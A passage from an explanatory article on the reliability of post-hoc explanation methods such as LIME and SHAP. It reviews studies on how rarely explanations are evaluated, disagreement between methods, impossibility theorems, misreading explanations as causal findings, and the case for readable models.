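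Chance also affects the new answers. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, a language model generates each piece of text partly by a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the answer changes after a paragraph is deleted, the cause may be the deletion or the random draw. Generating five answers for each set and averaging the scores reduces this noise but raises the cost of the explanation from $10 to $50.

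Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss two other ways to explain language models. Researchers at Anthropic have used attribution graphs to trace some of the steps between a prompt and a response inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. This method requires access to the model's internals. Users can also read the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Generating this reasoning takes much less computation than thousands of extra runs, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

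A company that rents a closed model can't use attribution graphs, but it can still use LIME and KernelSHAP because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. Both methods are most practical when the task resembles ordinary classification, such as sorting short insurance claims into "pay" and "review", because the input has few parts and the output can be a single probability.

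## How accurate the explanations are and how users read them

SHAP and LIME spread largely because they are convenient, so their wide use is not good evidence that their explanations are accurate. It would be if users regularly tested the explanations and dropped the tools that failed, but most published work contains no such test.

### How rarely researchers test an explanation

In *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saarela and Podgorelec recorded whether each of 512 application papers included an evaluation of its explanations. More than 58% did not. About 20% relied on anecdotal evidence, 8% asked experts in the subject, and 19% used some numerical measure. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some papers must be in more than one group. Low paper quality is unlikely to be the main reason so many lacked an evaluation, because the review included only articles that met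 at least seven of ten quality criteria.

A LIME surrogate may fit one prediction closely and the next one badly, so a good result on someone else's data is not enough to show that the explanations in a new paper are accurate. Researchers don't need to retest a thermometer in every paper, because it has about the same error wherever they use it.

Tests with people are even rarer. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported some kind of study with people.

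The true share of papers with a human study is probably a good deal higher. The 0.7% is correct only if none of the other 18,001 papers included one, but nobody checked them. The search also required a word like "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search missed any abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7%. They also cite a review of 300 conference papers in which one in five included an evaluation with users. If the true figure is between 7% and 20%, most researchers still don't test whether people understand their explanations.

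The human studies that exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report the number of participants, and several used only two or three experts. Many researchers recruited students to evaluate tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, which measures whether people like an explanation rather than whether they have understood the model.

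### When two methods disagree

An analyst can easily check an explanation by running a second method on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 of them almost always did this. But 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME coefficients and SHAP values measure different things. Instead, they compared the top five to ten features, their order, and their signs.

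Krishna and colleagues based six metrics on these habits. Four of them compare the top k features in two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k that appears in both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both position and sign match. The other two metrics compare any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

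Suppose two methods explain one applicant's risk of default as follows:

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.30 | 1 | +0.15 | 2 |
| Low savings | +0.20 | 2 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Income | −0.10 | 3 | +0.12 | 3 |
| Age | +0.05 | 4 | +0.02 | 4 |

With k = 3, both lists contain the same three features, so feature agreement is 1. Only income has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Missed payments and low savings have the same sign in both, but income does not, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature matches on both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. The features' ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Two of the three pairs of features are in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

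The two explanations therefore agree perfectly by one metric, feature agreement, and not at all by another. The applicant would probably care most about income, but feature agreement doesn't reflect that income lowered her risk according to method A and raised it according to method B.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One table, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features. When the researchers explained a neural network's predictions on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one method's list tended to be near the bottom of the other's. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which describes loan applicants by 20 features. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.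 LIME's instability between runs can't account for much of this disagreement, because the researchers drew so many samples that adding more barely changed the explanations.

These scores are easier to judge when compared with chance. On COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five out of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average, so a fairly high feature agreement there means little. The news articles averaged about 44 words. Two random rankings of 44 words would put the same word in a given position only about 2% of the time, so a rank agreement of 0.08 is low but still well above chance.

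LIME and KernelSHAP, using the same image regions as features, agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. This agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because the two methods work in much the same way and can make the same mistakes.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier linear model, which adds 5 points per missed payment, the slope is +5, but an applicant who has missed none has a SHAP value of −5 because the average is one. Both numbers are correct. One interviewee called it "a clear disagreement" when one method showed bankruptcy contributing to a loan refusal and another showed the opposite, but the methods may have been measuring different things.

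Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of how people choose between conflicting explanations. Each of the 25 participants, about half of them academics, compared five pairs of explanations of the neural network trained on COMPAS. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input, one of the gradient methods, 7.0% of the time. In 33% of cases they cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data better. Neither reason depends on the explanations being compared. In another 32% they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which could lead them to reject an accurate explanation of a model that behaves strangely.

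In this study's best-known result, 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules to settle disagreements or had no way to settle them. That is 12 of the 14 people who had met such disagreements at work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five had no solution. The other two used a measure such as fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets developers control how far to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. This could be useful if it leads to models that are easier to describe, since many methods give the same explanation for a simple enough model. But agreement alone does not show that an explanation is accurate.

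### What SHAP can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often use SHAP to work out how a model's output would change if one feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP may do no better than random guessing at this task.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the case. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

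For example, two models might score applicants by one feature, their existing debt in thousands of dollars. Half the people in the data owe 0 and half owe 10, and we want to explain the score each model gives someone who owes 5.

| Debt | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Score from model B | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 50, and both average 20 over the data, so SHAP assigns debt a value of +30 in each case. But a little more debt would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B. Someone who sees only the +30 can't tell which model scored her. A linear fit to the scores at debt levels of 4, 5 and 6 has a slope of +10 for A and −10 for B, so someone using LIME with a narrow neighbourhood could tell them apart.

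The applicant's credit can also change when nothing changes near her. If model A gave people who owe 10 a score of 200, the average would rise to 110 and her credit would become −60. If it gave them a score of 80, the average would be 50 and her credit would be zero, even though her score would still depend steeply on her debt. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example. Researchers studying cancer trials had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival, but a value near zero does not justify that conclusion.

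The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around the case, and that the data used for the average include some values outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

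Now take any rule that looks only at the credits and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the score rises with debt. Call its sensitivity the probability that it answers "yes" when the truth is yes, and its specificity the probability that it answers "no" when the truth is no, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "yes" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Each pair adds up to 1, and the theorem shows that no rule based on the credits can get a higher total.

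The theorem uses worst-case measures of sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads people about typical models. A rule could fail on models A and B and still work on most networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. They proved that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the credit and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions.

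They then trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For each feature, they used the explanations to predict whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had accuracy close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and ordinary gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

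The tests show less about LIME in everyday use. The image tests used single pixels as features instead of superpixels. On tabular data, the researchers' version of LIME added random noise to the features instead of binning them, so its good results may not hold under the software's default settings. The theorem assumes models whose output can follow sloping lines, but a tree model's output changes in steps. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover SHAP on boosted trees, although two tree models could easily produce the scores in the debt table.

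The theorem limits what people can learn from the credits, not what they can learn from the model. An analyst who wants to know whether more debt raises the score can change the debt and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show how many runs this takes when the question is whether the output reacts to a feature at all. Suppose the feature can move by up to δ, the smallest change in output that matters is ε, and the output never changes faster than L units per unit of the feature. If the output does change by ε somewhere, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. Each random test point has a chance of landing in that stretch, and n points will detect the change with probability

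1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never raises a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each point has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five points detect it 92% of the time. A much steeper model, with L = 100, would need about 575 points for a 90% chance of detecting it. The number of points needed also grows quickly when several features can vary together. For ten features with L = 1, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000. The analyst also needs a value for L, which can be hard to find for a large network.

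LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of model runs for one explanation. Someone with a specific question about one or two features would often do better using those runs to test it directly.

### Credit for a feature the model never learned to use

In the preprint *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether explanation methods give credit to features that merely accompany a prediction, as a person might make up a reason after a decision. They call this error explanatory inversion.

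To test for it, they trained models on artificial data and planted a misleading feature in the test data. In the table, they took a feature that had been pure noise during training and made it follow the outcome. In the images, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture of a square. In the text, they inserted an irrelevant word into most sentences of one class. The models had learned nothing useful from these features, so a good explanation should hardly change.

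Their inversion score combines two quantities. R, the reliance on outputs, measures how closely changes in the credits follow changes in the model's output. F, the faithfulness, is the average change in output when a feature is removed, weighted by the credits. The score is

√[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

where 0 is best and 1 is worst. As percentages, some of the results were:

| Data and model | Method | Score before planting | Score after planting |
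|---|---|---|---|
| Table, random forest | SHAP | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Table, random forest | LIME | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Images, convolutional network | SHAP | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Images, convolutional network | LIME | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Text, small language model | SHAP | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| Text, small language model | LIME | 58.0 | 58.5 |

The scores before planting don't support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that every method suffers from inversion. Suppose a model uses two features, and removing either one changes the output by 0.2. An explanation that gives them equal credit is exactly right, yet F is only 0.2, so the score is 0.57 even if R is zero. Penalising R is also odd, because a feature's credit should change when that feature changes the output.

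The rise after planting is better evidence, as long as the planted feature doesn't affect the model's output. A network trained on images without a bright pixel in the corner may still react to one, and then an explanation that highlights the pixel is correct.

For the table, the researchers also compared the credits with the features that had generated the data. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SHAP and LIME scored between 86 and 89 before the researchers planted the feature and between 81 and 85 afterwards. The planted feature distorted the explanations, but most of the credit still went to the right features.

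Their proposed repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, changes each feature slightly without changing the prediction, recomputes the credits, and shrinks those that vary a lot. It lowers the overall score much more than it reduces the rise caused by planting a misleading feature. For SHAP on the random forest, the repair lowered the score from 24.0 to 14.1 before planting and from 38.2 to 28.7 after, so the planted feature still raised the score by 14.6 points, compared with 14.2 without the repair. Across all the tests, the repair reduced this rise by an average of only 1.8 points.

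These errors are accidental, but a developer can also deliberately build a model that makes LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

### Reading a model's explanation as a fact about the world

Even an accurate explanation can mislead readers who take it as a description of the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reviewed 181 business papers and found this mistake in 42.5% of them. A typical case is treating a positive SHAP value as proof that a feature promotes an outcome, when it shows only that the feature raised the model's prediction. Some papers gave managers advice on this basis.

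The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals and, by subtraction, about 54% among the other 125. Stricter peer review or more careful authors could explain the difference. The counts depend on judgements about wording. To make them, the researchers compared their own coding with a language model's and resolved the differences.

The mistake would matter less if accurate models usually learned the true relationships. To test whether they do, the researchers created 81 artificial datasets in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome. They trained the best model they could find for each dataset, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and checked whether the explanations gave the right direction for each feature's effect and ranked the features correctly.

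On average, both methods did well, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, the rank correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. Researchers with real data don't know the true relationships, so they can't tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

A major cause is that equally accurate models can rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. On one dataset, ten models had accuracies within three percentage points of each other, but one feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. SHAP may have described every model correctly, but the rankings can't all accurately describe the world. The problem was worst when features were strongly correlated, because a model can then use one in place of another.

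This suggests a practical check, which is to train several equally good models and compare their explanations. When the models' rankings agreed with each other, they were also more likely to agree with the truth, with a correlation across the datasets of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. The check worked less well for the direction of effects, where the correlations were 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. Comparing the models' predictions instead of their explanations was almost no help in judging whether the rankings were right. Averaging the explanations over ten models helped somewhat but did not remove the worst failures.

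The researchers recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other methods. For example, if breakfast ranks highest in a hotel chain's SHAP chart, the chain could try a better breakfast in a few hotels before paying for one in all of them.

### Developers who looked for faults

Experts misread these tools as well. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much. Krishna and colleagues summarise the study as showing that data scientists did not understand the tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

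In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 people to use SHAP and LIME to look for faults in Californian housing data. Fourteen were computer science students, and the rest were developers, data scientists or researchers. Weber had planted two faults in the data. He had replaced the median income for a quarter of the expensive districts and swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. Two participants found a fault using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME.

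Despite this, the participants generally felt that they understood the model, found its explanations plausible and had confidence in it. A tool that gives people a false sense of understanding may be worse than no tool, because they stop looking. But the study had no group that searched without SHAP or LIME, so it can't show whether the tools helped a little, made no difference or did harm.

The snow in the husky experiment was easier to notice than the swapped labels, because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. To notice the swap, a participant had to find it strange that the number of households mattered so much and longitude so little. An explanation can show which features a model relies on, but readers have to know enough about the subject to judge whether it should.

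In a separate survey of 17 people, Weber found that those with more experience in data science were more confident reading the output of LIME and SHAP. Half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit for finding faults, while the less experienced were uncertain or sceptical. He suspects that experienced users may mostly use the explanations to confirm problems they already had in mind. This could still save them time, but it gives them little protection against faults they haven't thought of.

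### Readable models as an alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead. Suh and colleagues note that she uses "interpretable" only for such models, not for black boxes explained afterwards.

She argues that a simpler explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell which. A judge or doctor who relies on it has to worry about both the model and the explanation. A readable model removes the second worry, because people can read the model itself instead of a separate explanation.

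Rudin argues that for tables with meaningful features, readable models are often not much less accurate than complex ones. The Rashomon effect supports her argument, because if many different models are about equally accurate, there is a fair chance that one of them is readable. In the disagreement study by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression and the neural network were both 84% accurate on COMPAS. The participants were choosing between conflicting explanations of a network that a readable model could have replaced without any loss of accuracy, though Krishna and colleagues do not dwell on this. On German Credit, logistic regression was 74% accurate, compared with 70% for the network and 75% for the random forest.

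Simple models don't always do so well. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, the network clearly beat linear regression, although a better choice of readable model might have closed some of the gap. Accurate models that people can read are much harder to build for photographs and long texts.

The best defence of post-hoc explanation is that many people who need to understand a model did not choose it. An auditor can't tell a bank to rebuild its fraud system before she examines it, and a bank can't rewrite a vendor's credit score. They often have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation methods. On this view, an explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if someone follows it up, as with a medical screening test.

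Readability does not guarantee understanding either. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. People can also mistake a readable model's coefficients for facts about the world, just as they can with the values in a SHAP chart.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply best to different situations. When an organisation is building a new model from tabular data, and the model's decisions will seriously affect people, Rudin's case is strongest. It then makes sense to try a readable model first and ask for evidence that a black box is clearly better. The defence is strongest when the model already exists or no readable model comes close to its accuracy. Even then, it doesn't justify using a SHAP chart as the only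 safeguard, because it relies mainly on people checking the explanation against something else.

### Where imperfect explanations have helped

LIME and SHAP have succeeded most clearly at finding faults that people can recognise and then confirm. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, workers used LIME to clean up a text classifier. The classifier's performance on new web pages confirmed that the edits had worked, whether or not every coefficient in the explanations was accurate. The gap that Lundberg and colleagues found in anaesthesia data with SHAP could be checked against the hospital's records.

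Saarela and Podgorelec mention another debugging success, from a study of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. People who followed a procedure called AAR/AI found more bugs and identified them more precisely. The gain came from that procedure, so it is only indirect evidence for LIME and SHAP. Another study they reviewed found that explanations led to more efficient factory layouts, although the explanations were still hard to interpret.

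Explanations can help with debugging even if some of them are wrong. Suppose one of 40 columns in a dataset is faulty, and a developer needs ten minutes to check each column. If she checks them in random order, she will need 20.5 checks on average to find the fault. Now suppose SHAP puts the faulty column in its top five 60% of the time. If she checks those five first, she will need about 3 checks when SHAP is right and about 23 when it is wrong, or 11 on average. This saves her an average of more than an hour and a half, even though SHAP misses the fault in 40% of cases.

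The calculation assumes that she recognises the fault when she looks at the column containing it, which most of Weber's participants failed to do. It also assumes that she keeps looking if the top five columns are fine. If she stops there and declares the data clean, she will miss the fault 40% of the time.

A refused borrower can't check an explanation as easily as the developer can. If a SHAP chart wrongly suggests that paying off her debt will improve her score, she may spend a year paying it off before she learns the chart was wrong. The lender could check in seconds by running the model with a lower debt.
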